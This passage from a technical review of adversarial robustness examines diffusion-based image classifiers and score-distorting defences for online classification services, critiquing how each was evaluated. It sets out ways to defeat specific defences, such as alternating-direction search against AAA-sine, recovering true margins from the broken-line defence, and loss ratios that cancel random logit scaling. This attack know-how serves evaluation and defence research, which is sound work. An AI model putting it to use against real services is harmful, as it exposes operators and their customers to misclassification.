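The diffusion classifier can be differentiated directly because each noise level contributes a separate error, so the gradient doesn't pass through a long chain of denoising steps. The likelihood step is harder to differentiate because doing so requires second derivatives, as with GDMP's guidance. Chen and colleagues used BPDA by default, treating the likelihood step as the identity, and passed the resulting gradients to AutoAttack.

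Exact gradients were available only for a version with one likelihood step, because second derivatives need too much memory. The "Lagrange" attack adds the denoising error, computed without a class label, to its objective, which steers it toward adversarial images that already have high likelihood under the model. The feature-matching attack changes an image so that its class scores resemble those of a real image from another class. All these results are for L∞ changes of up to 8/255 on 512 images.

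| Likelihood steps | Attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | BPDA | 89.85% | 75.67% |
| 5 | Lagrange | 89.85% | 77.54% |
| 5 | Feature matching | 89.85% | 90.04% |
| 5 | Feature matching with AutoAttack's losses | 89.85% | 86.72% |
| 1 | BPDA | 90.71% | 69.92% |
| 1 | Exact gradients | 90.71% | 69.53% |

Accuracy under feature matching was slightly higher than clean accuracy, so the attack had no effect, and its failure is not evidence of robustness. A similar doubt applies to StAdv, an attack that bends the image slightly instead of changing pixel values independently. The plain diffusion classifier scored 93.55% under StAdv, exactly its clean accuracy, and RDC scored 89.45%. Either these models are almost unaffected by bending or the attack was not working. The paper's claim of an average lead of more than 30 points across threat models depends heavily on the StAdv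 scores.

The last two rows are the best evidence for RDC. Attacks using exact gradients fooled it on only two more images than attacks using BPDA, and Chen and colleagues concluded that BPDA is strong enough to evaluate the full method. That conclusion extrapolates from one likelihood step to five. BPDA's errors can build up quickly over a few steps, as they did for ADP, whose accuracy halved under exact gradients. BPDA also leaves the likelihood step out of the gradient, and that step accounts for most of RDC's advantage over the plain diffusion classifier.

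Randomness seems to be a smaller problem. Repeated gradients of RDC pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of about 0.98. On a 64-image subset, accuracy was 68.75% whether the attack used one draw or averaged over five or ten. The result for the likelihood step in front of an ordinary network is more suspect. Sampling one noise level instead of averaging over all of them raised its score from 2.34% to 71.68%. Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to a smoother loss surface and cite a test with 100 draws, but the figure they cite shows how much the gradients vary, not accuracy under attack. When the likelihood step was followed by the diffusion classifier instead, the same change added only 7 points.

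The paper reports no separate result for a numerical gradient attack. At 1.43 seconds per classification, one SPSA step with 8,192 directions would take about six and a half hours per image. Chen and colleagues derived an NES-like formula for the gradient of the denoising error, which avoids differentiating the network, but they did not use it in their experiments.

The tests on other datasets used small samples. On 128 CIFAR-100 images, RDC kept 53.12% accuracy, about 10 points more than the best adversarially trained network in the comparison. On 256 images from a nine-class version of ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 4/255, it kept 58.40%, but its lead was under two points, well within sampling error.

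### An AutoAttack score from another network

*Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) reports that a diffusion classifier with no adversarial training had 79.52% accuracy under AutoAttack at an L∞ limit of 0.05, or almost 13 brightness levels. Chen and colleagues tested the plain diffusion classifier at a smaller limit and measured less than half that accuracy.

The classifier uses Stable Diffusion 2.0, a text-to-image model, with the class names as prompts. It compares all ten CIFAR-10 classes at 50 noise levels, drops the five with the highest errors, and compares the other five at 500. AutoAttack generated its images against an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and never used the diffusion classifier's gradients or queried its scores, so the result measures only how well the attack transfers from that network to the diffusion classifier.

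The AutoAttack evaluation was weak even as a transfer test. When the ResNet-50 was attacked with 40-step PGD instead, the diffusion classifier's accuracy was 42.30%. AutoAttack is normally the stronger attack, but it can stop as soon as the target network misclassifies the image. Its images may therefore lie only just across the ResNet-50's decision boundary, while PGD keeps perturbing the image after the label has changed.

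In the same paper, fine-tuning the diffusion model on attacked images with their correct labels raised the AutoAttack score to 82.81% and the PGD score to 70.02%. As with ensemble adversarial training, the model learned to resist adversarial images generated against another network, which does not necessarily protect it against direct attacks.

### What the certificates prove

A certificate gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas every attack gives an upper bound. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, first derived one for the plain diffusion classifier. Its errors are averages over Gaussian noise, and such averages cannot change arbitrarily fast as the image changes. If no class probability can change by more than L per unit of L2 distance, the correct class stays ahead for every perturbation smaller than

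R = (p_A − p_B) / 2L

where p_A is a lower bound on the correct class's probability and p_B an upper bound on the highest other one. R cannot exceed 0.39 even when p_A is 1 and p_B is 0. With p_A = 0.7 and p_B = 0.2, it is about 0.195. The average on CIFAR-10 was 0.156.

At an L2 limit of 0.5, this method therefore certifies no images. The plain classifier labeled 76.95% of images correctly under the attack, so its robust accuracy at this limit is between zero and 76.95%.

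Randomised smoothing gives larger radii. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If p_A and p_B now stand for bounds on the shares of the vote, the safe radius is

R = (σ/2) [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

where Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.32. The shares come from sampling, so the guarantee holds with high confidence, not certainty.

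The original diffusion classifier is designed for clean images, so Chen and colleagues derived versions that score noisy ones. The best version first denoises the noisy image once without giving the network a class. It then adds more noise and measures how closely the network reproduces that first result when given each class. The last column below divides each L2 radius by √3,072 to give the largest L∞ change it is certain to cover.

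| L2 radius | Accuracy without perturbation | Certified accuracy | L∞ change covered, in brightness levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 91.2% | 82.2% | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 91.2% | 70.7% | 2.3 |
| 0.75 | 91.2% | 54.5% | 3.5 |
| 1.0 | 77.3% | 38.2% | 4.6 |

None of these radii covers the usual L∞ limit of 8 levels, which would need an L2 radius of 1.74. The certificates also apply only to the plain and smoothed classifiers, not to RDC with its likelihood step, so they give no lower bound for RDC's 75.67%.

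Diffusion classifiers take even more computation than the attacks. Testing ten classes on 10,000 noisy copies at each of 1,000 noise levels takes 100 million network runs per image, though the paper gives the figure as a billion. At the plain classifier's speed of about a millisecond per run, that is roughly 27 hours. Using the same noisy image for every class makes the errors easier to compare, and the paper reports that as few as eight noise levels are then enough to maintain accuracy.

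### No independent re-test of RDC

We found no independent re-evaluation of RDC from 2025 or 2026. RobustBench's rules exclude RDC, and *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) notes that the defences excluded by those rules need more careful and computationally intensive evaluation.

The closest evidence comes from related purifiers. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, list a score of 71.68% for the likelihood step with an ordinary network, but they almost certainly copied this score and the clean accuracy, since both match the original paper to the last digit. They did re-test CLIPure, which purifies an image by taking gradient steps on its own objective. The original CLIPure tests omitted the second derivatives, as earlier code for GDMP did, and so treated each step as the identity in the backward pass. BPDA makes the same approximation for RDC's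 likelihood step. With the second derivatives restored, the accuracy of the two versions of CLIPure fell from 91.1% and 88.0% under AutoAttack to zero.

The effect is sometimes smaller. TARO, their own purifier, scored 88.27% under PGD with an approximate gradient and 71.09% when AutoAttack differentiated through every step, though the AutoAttack test used only 128 images. AAOpt, an earlier purifier of theirs, scored about 85% in both tests.

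RDC's one-step result suggests that it may be more robust than CLIPure, but testing the published version would require exact gradients through all five likelihood steps. Memory need not prevent this, because with the checkpointing that Kassis and colleagues used on GDMP, five steps should need little more memory than one.

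## Defences that distort the attacker's gradient estimate (2021–2026)

From 2021, several groups designed defences for online image-recognition services, whose customers see the scores returned but not the network's weights. Without retraining the network, the operator alters the scores or adds noise while computing them, so that an attacker who compares scores gets a poor estimate of the gradient.

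Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, state that their defence does not improve worst-case robustness. It is meant to stop attackers who rely on the classifier's scores and can make only a limited number of queries, which is a narrower aim than robustness against an attacker with full access.

### What noise does to a finite difference

Byun, Go and Kim (2021) found in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* that adding a little random noise to every input could neutralise most query-based attacks. Other defences add the noise to a hidden layer or to the logits.

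Suppose each returned loss carries independent noise with standard deviation σ. An attacker who probes at distance δ along a direction v then computes

[ f(x + δv) + e₁ − f(x − δv) − e₂ ] / 2δ

where e₁ and e₂ are the two noise values. Their difference has a standard deviation of √2σ, so the estimated slope has noise of σ/(√2δ). Repeating each query k times and averaging divides this by √k. To reduce the noise to a fraction r of a slope s, the attacker needs

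k = σ² / (2δ²r²s²)

With σ = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and a slope of 1, 50 repeats reduce the noise to the size of the slope, and 5,000 reduce it to a tenth of the slope. Doubling δ divides both repeat counts by four, so a wider probe can greatly reduce the number of queries needed.

When the defender adds noise of standard deviation ν to every pixel value, the loss varies by about ν‖g‖, where g is the gradient. The length of g then cancels from the relative error. For SPSA with n directions and D pixel values, the relative squared error becomes about

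D(1 + ν²/2δ²) / n

Without the defence it is about D/n, so input noise multiplies the number of queries needed by 1 + ν²/2δ². For ν = 0.02 the factor depends heavily on the probe:

| Probe size δ | Increase in queries |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 201 times |
| 0.01 | 3 times |
| 0.02 | 1.5 times |

Qin, Fan and colleagues also concluded in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) that the ratio of the defender's noise to the attacker's probe determines the attack's outcome. When both were 0.01, NES almost never failed on CIFAR-10. They criticised earlier work for overestimating how well small noise defends a model.

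They then tuned the attacks' probes and repeats against noise of 0.02 on a CIFAR-10 network. NES still succeeded on 95% of images, and its successful attacks averaged 843 queries, compared with 466 without the defence. The noise also lowered clean accuracy from 96.6% to 93.6%. An attacker can't widen the probe indefinitely, though. On ImageNet, increasing it from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%.

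### When repeating a query helps

When estimating a gradient, an attacker gains more from using two queries to test a new direction than to repeat an old one. Both average out the defender's noise, but a new direction also reduces the estimator's own error. Random search is different because it must keep or discard each proposal after a single comparison.

Qin and colleagues gave each attack 10,000 queries against noise of 0.02. Repeating each query ten times cut the failure rate of Square Attack on CIFAR-10 from 30.1% to 12.1%, but slightly raised that of NES on ImageNet, from 76.2% to 78.1%. The NES test used a probe of 0.001, for which the formula above predicts a 201-fold increase in queries, so ten repeats could not have compensated for the noise.

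Their theory suggests that averaging has limited effect, because one term in their bound on the attacker's error remains no matter how many repeats the attacker averages. But Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, object that this is an upper bound. The actual error may be much smaller, so a defender needs a lower bound on it.

Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, analysed how often noise in a hidden layer makes random search choose wrongly. If proposals typically change the loss by a, the noise in a comparison has standard deviation b, and both are normally distributed, the probability of a wrong choice is

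arctan(b/a) / π

This is 25% when b equals a and about 40% when b is three times a. In the second case, nine repeats bring it back to 25%. It never exceeds 50%, so the protection levels off as the noise grows.

Their analysis assumes that the noise leaves the network's average output unchanged. As they point out, this means every adversarial example for the original network is also one for the defended network.

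If a defence's noise can change the label, an attacker can also submit the same image again. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) compared randomised smoothing with a version that reuses the same noise for every prediction. Under PGD, the two were about equally robust once each prediction combined around five noisy copies. When an attacker kept resubmitting an image, only randomised smoothing lost accuracy.

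### Random logit scaling

In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) propose RLS, a defence that multiplies all the logits by one random positive number m, redrawn for each query. The order of the classes stays the same, so the predicted label and clean accuracy don't change. With m between 0.5 and 10, logits of 8, 5 and 4 have a true margin of 3, but the attacker sees a margin anywhere from 1.5 to 30.

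Averaging out this kind of noise takes many queries. For that range, the standard deviation of m is 52% of its mean, so an attacker who wants to detect a 1% fall in the margin must repeat each query about 5,500 times just to make the noise as small as the change.

Dashtbani and colleagues added averaging to Square Attack and ran it on a CIFAR-10 network at an L∞ limit of 0.05, or 12.75 brightness levels. The table shows how often the attack succeeded. The results for one and ten repeats come from 2,000 images, and the others from 1,000.

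| Defence | 1 query per proposal | 10 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLS, m from 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 55.5% | 62.5% | 74.1% |
| RLS, m from 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 42.5% | 75.7% | 73.2% |
| Input noise of 0.02 | 57.0% | 74.2% | 94.9% | 84.9% |
| Noise on logits | 56.5% | 69.9% | 87.2% | 84.4% |
| Noise on features | 58.9% | 71.6% | 84.9% | 83.9% |

RLS outperformed the noise defences in every column, but averaging roughly doubled the attack's success against it. In a separate test without averaging, raising the budget from 5,000 to 10,000 queries added only about two percentage points. Dashtbani and colleagues took this as evidence of genuine robustness, but the table suggests that the search without averaging had become stuck. An image that happens to draw a very small m gets a margin so low that later, better images may never beat it.

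The paper's adaptive test uses only averaging, which an attacker may not need. In the paper's threat model, the service returns logits scaled by m, and m cancels from any ratio of logit differences. The DLR loss in AutoAttack is such a ratio, so a Square Attack guided by it would get the same loss values with or without RLS. If the service returns probabilities, the attacker can compute the same ratio from the differences between their logarithms, unless m is large enough to round the smaller probabilities to zero.

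### Reversing the slope

The defence of Chen and colleagues, called AAA after their paper's title, involves no randomness. It divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ = 6 and reverses the direction of change within each one. In its linear form, a true margin L comes back as

2c − L

where c is the middle of the interval that contains L. Between 0 and 6, c is 3, so a true margin of 5 comes back as 1 and a margin of 4 comes back as 2. The attacker has made progress, but the returned margin has gone up. Repeating the query gives the same answer, so averaging cannot correct the error. Only a probe wide enough to change the margin by about 6 would reveal the overall downward trend.

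AAA then adjusts the logits to approximate the new margin while keeping the network's reported confidence close to its actual accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a network with AAA kept 80.59% accuracy after 2,500 queries of Square Attack, compared with 67.44% for an adversarially trained network and 0.09% for the undefended network. AAA did not reduce clean accuracy, and it lowered the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 3.52% to 2.46%.

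An attacker who knows about the reversal can search for higher margins instead of lower ones. When Chen and colleagues tried this for 100 queries, accuracy fell from 81.36% to 57.31%. They therefore proposed AAA-sine, whose curve rises in some parts of each interval and falls in others. It kept about 76% accuracy against the same reversed search, which was also limited to 100 queries.

Two groups broke AAA-sine in 2026 by alternating between lowering and raising the loss. PendulumAttack, from Dashtbani and colleagues, starts like Square Attack, keeping proposals that lower the loss. After k failures in a row, it switches to keeping proposals that raise the loss, and it switches back after another k. With k = 10, it raised the success rate against AAA-sine on CIFAR-10 from 45.8% to 81.4%. Successful attacks averaged 2,946 queries, compared with 115 for Square Attack on the undefended network.

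Fu and colleagues designed almost the same attack and tested it on ImageNet classifiers with 2,500 queries. On one of them, accuracy fell from 61.7% to 41.5% with AAA-sine and from 79.9% to 17.5% with the linear version.

### A broken line

Fu and colleagues replaced the smooth curve with a discontinuous one. Within each interval, narrow ranges of the true margin alternate between an upper branch, where the returned margin rises with the true one, and a lower branch, where it falls as the true one rises. They argue that an attacker can't tell which branch a value comes from, and so doesn't know which direction to follow.

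An attacker who knows the settings can tell, because the branches never overlap. With the published values, every returned margin between 0 and 1.8 comes from the lower branch of the first interval, and every one between 1.8 and 6 comes from its upper branch. A true margin of 4 comes back as either 0.6 or 4.6, and

(1.8 − 0.6) / 0.3 = (4.6 − 1.8) / 0.7 = 4

The attacker can therefore recover the true margin from every answer without extra queries. The defence depends on keeping two numbers secret. The linear form of AAA has the same weakness, apart from its small calibration adjustments.

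In the paper's own tests, one ImageNet network with this defence kept 66.3% accuracy under the strongest of four versions of Square Attack. That version sometimes keeps a worse proposal to escape a trap. Without the defence, it still left the same network with 61.5% accuracy, whereas the standard version left it with 3.1%. The version behind the 66.3% is therefore too weak to support a worst-case claim. Carlini and colleagues recommend a similar check for randomised defences, in which evaluators first fix the randomness and confirm that the attack then succeeds.

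### Gradient confusion

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, proposed a defence that uses the network's own gradients to mislead the attacker. Let f be the attacker's loss, the highest probability minus the second highest, and f̃ the same loss computed from the altered probabilities. The gradient confusion defence (GCD) looks for altered probabilities that minimise

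⟨∇ₓ f(x), ∇ₓ f̃(x)⟩

while changing the list of probabilities by at most 0.5 in total. A negative inner product means that the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions. For each query, GCD works as follows.

1. Compute the probabilities, the gradient of f with respect to the logits, and the Jacobian J, which lists how fast each logit changes with each pixel value.
2. Calculate the target −JᵀJ∇_z f, where ∇_z f is the gradient with respect to the logits.
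3. Search for permitted probabilities whose own loss gradient lines up with this target as closely as possible.
4. Rescale them to sum to one. If the top class has changed, swap the two values to restore the label.

On ImageNet, GCD alters only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities before rescaling, to save time. It adds about 15% to the time per query.

The calculation assumes that a small change to the image changes the altered logits in the same way as the original logits. But GCD runs a new search for every image, and an attacker's finite difference compares the results of two such searches. The attacker's estimated direction may therefore differ from the one GCD is designed to produce, so the evidence for GCD comes from its experiments.

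These used 1,000 images per dataset and at most 1,000 queries per image. On a CIFAR-10 network, with an L∞ limit of 0.05 for the first three rows and an L2 limit of 1 for the last, the attacks succeeded at these rates:

| Attack | No defence | RLS | AAA-sine | GCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, L∞ | 99.4% | 47.3% | 43.4% | 30.7% |
| SignHunter, L∞ | 99.0% | 21.1% | 32.1% | 14.5% |
| Bandit, L∞ | 98.0% | 25.1% | 38.1% | 28.1% |
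| Square Attack, L2 | 87.8% | 12.8% | 9.8% | 4.2% |

SignHunter estimates only the signs of the slopes, and Bandit reuses information from earlier gradient estimates. GCD had the lowest attack success rate in three of the four rows. AAA-sine did better on ViT-B/16, an ImageNet network, where Square Attack at the L∞ limit succeeded on 26.7% of images with AAA-sine and 33.8% with GCD.

Javeri and colleagues also added EOT averaging, with ten repeats, and PendulumAttack to Square Attack on ViT-B/16:

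| Defence | EOT | PendulumAttack | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA-sine | 21.9% | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| RLS | 36.2% | 23.6% | 36.2% |
| GCD | 24.0% | 30.1% | 30.1% |

They treat the last column as the worst case and conclude that GCD is the most robust. But plain Square Attack did better against GCD than either adaptive version, so the worst case for GCD is at least 33.8%. Neither adaptive version was designed for GCD. Averaging was bound to do worse because GCD is deterministic, so ten repeats return the same answer. PendulumAttack had too few queries. Its successful attacks on AAA-sine had averaged almost 3,000 queries on CIFAR-10, three times the budget here.

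GCD's mechanism is also unclear from the measured angles. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the direction GCD exposed during an attack differed from the undefended direction by 25–28 degrees on average. For small random steps, the chance that an angle this large reverses a comparison is the angle divided by 180 degrees, or about 16%. An attacker who followed the exposed gradient would still make nearly 90% of the normal progress per step. Errors of this size seem too small to cut Square Attack's success from 99.4% to 30.7%. Part of the protection may come from jumps between the results of separate searches, which an adaptive attack might be able to smooth out.

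### The defenders' case

The strongest practical argument for these defences is that they require little computation and barely affect the labels ordinary users receive. RLS and GCD keep clean accuracy exactly, and AAA changes it by a fraction of a percentage point, whereas adversarial training usually lowers it by several points and requires retraining the network. The defences preserve the scores less well. GCD changed the ImageNet probabilities by an average total of 0.58, more than its nominal limit and about twice as much as AAA. These changes matter to customers who rely on the confidence scores.

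An operator can also hinder attackers by charging for queries, restricting them, or looking for long runs of similar images. Chen and colleagues add that outsiders don't know which defence they face and must use queries to find out. Price alone is a weak barrier, however, since the average successful PendulumAttack would have cost about $7 at Clarifai's 2018 rate.

### What remains open to attack

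All these defences leave the original network's adversarial examples in place, or nearly so, and an attacker can find them without using the distorted scores. AAA, RLS, GCD and the broken-line defence return essentially the same labels as the undefended network, so label-only attacks work as before. HopSkipJump fooled undefended CIFAR-10 networks on about 70% of images within 1,000 queries, the budget in the GCD tests, at the smaller perturbation limit of 8/255. Chen and colleagues, Fu and colleagues, and Dashtbani and colleagues all acknowledge this gap. Chen's and Dashtbani's groups argue that label-only attacks need many more queries than score-based ones, but that argument is weaker when the defence stops score-based attacks from working.

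Transfer attacks also do not rely on the scores. QueryNet combines transfer with queries by training substitute networks on the service's answers. In the AAA paper, QueryNet reduced the defended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 49.63%, compared with 80.59% under Square Attack. If the weights leak, an attacker can remove the score-altering step and run PGD on the underlying network.

Combining a score defence with adversarial training avoids relying on secrecy alone, because the network keeps the robustness it gained in training even if an attacker gets past the defence. Adding AAA to an adversarially trained network raised its accuracy under Square Attack from 67.44% to 80.13%.

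### Which claim each test supports

| Test that the defence withstands | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| A standard score-based attack with Q queries | That attack, with those settings, usually fails within Q queries |
| Score-based attacks designed for the defence, with Q queries | Attackers who know the defence and use those methods usually need more than Q queries |
| The above, plus label-only and transfer attacks | The service resists the tested kinds of outside attacker within that budget |
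| Strong attacks with full access to the network underneath | The network itself may be robust within the norm limit, and the surviving accuracy is an upper bound |

The published results for RLS, AAA and GCD mostly support claims of the first kind, with some evidence for the second. Running AutoAttack on the altered scores would not support the last claim. Chen and colleagues expect AAA to raise the AutoAttack result "in an undesirable manner", since the underlying network is no more robust than before.
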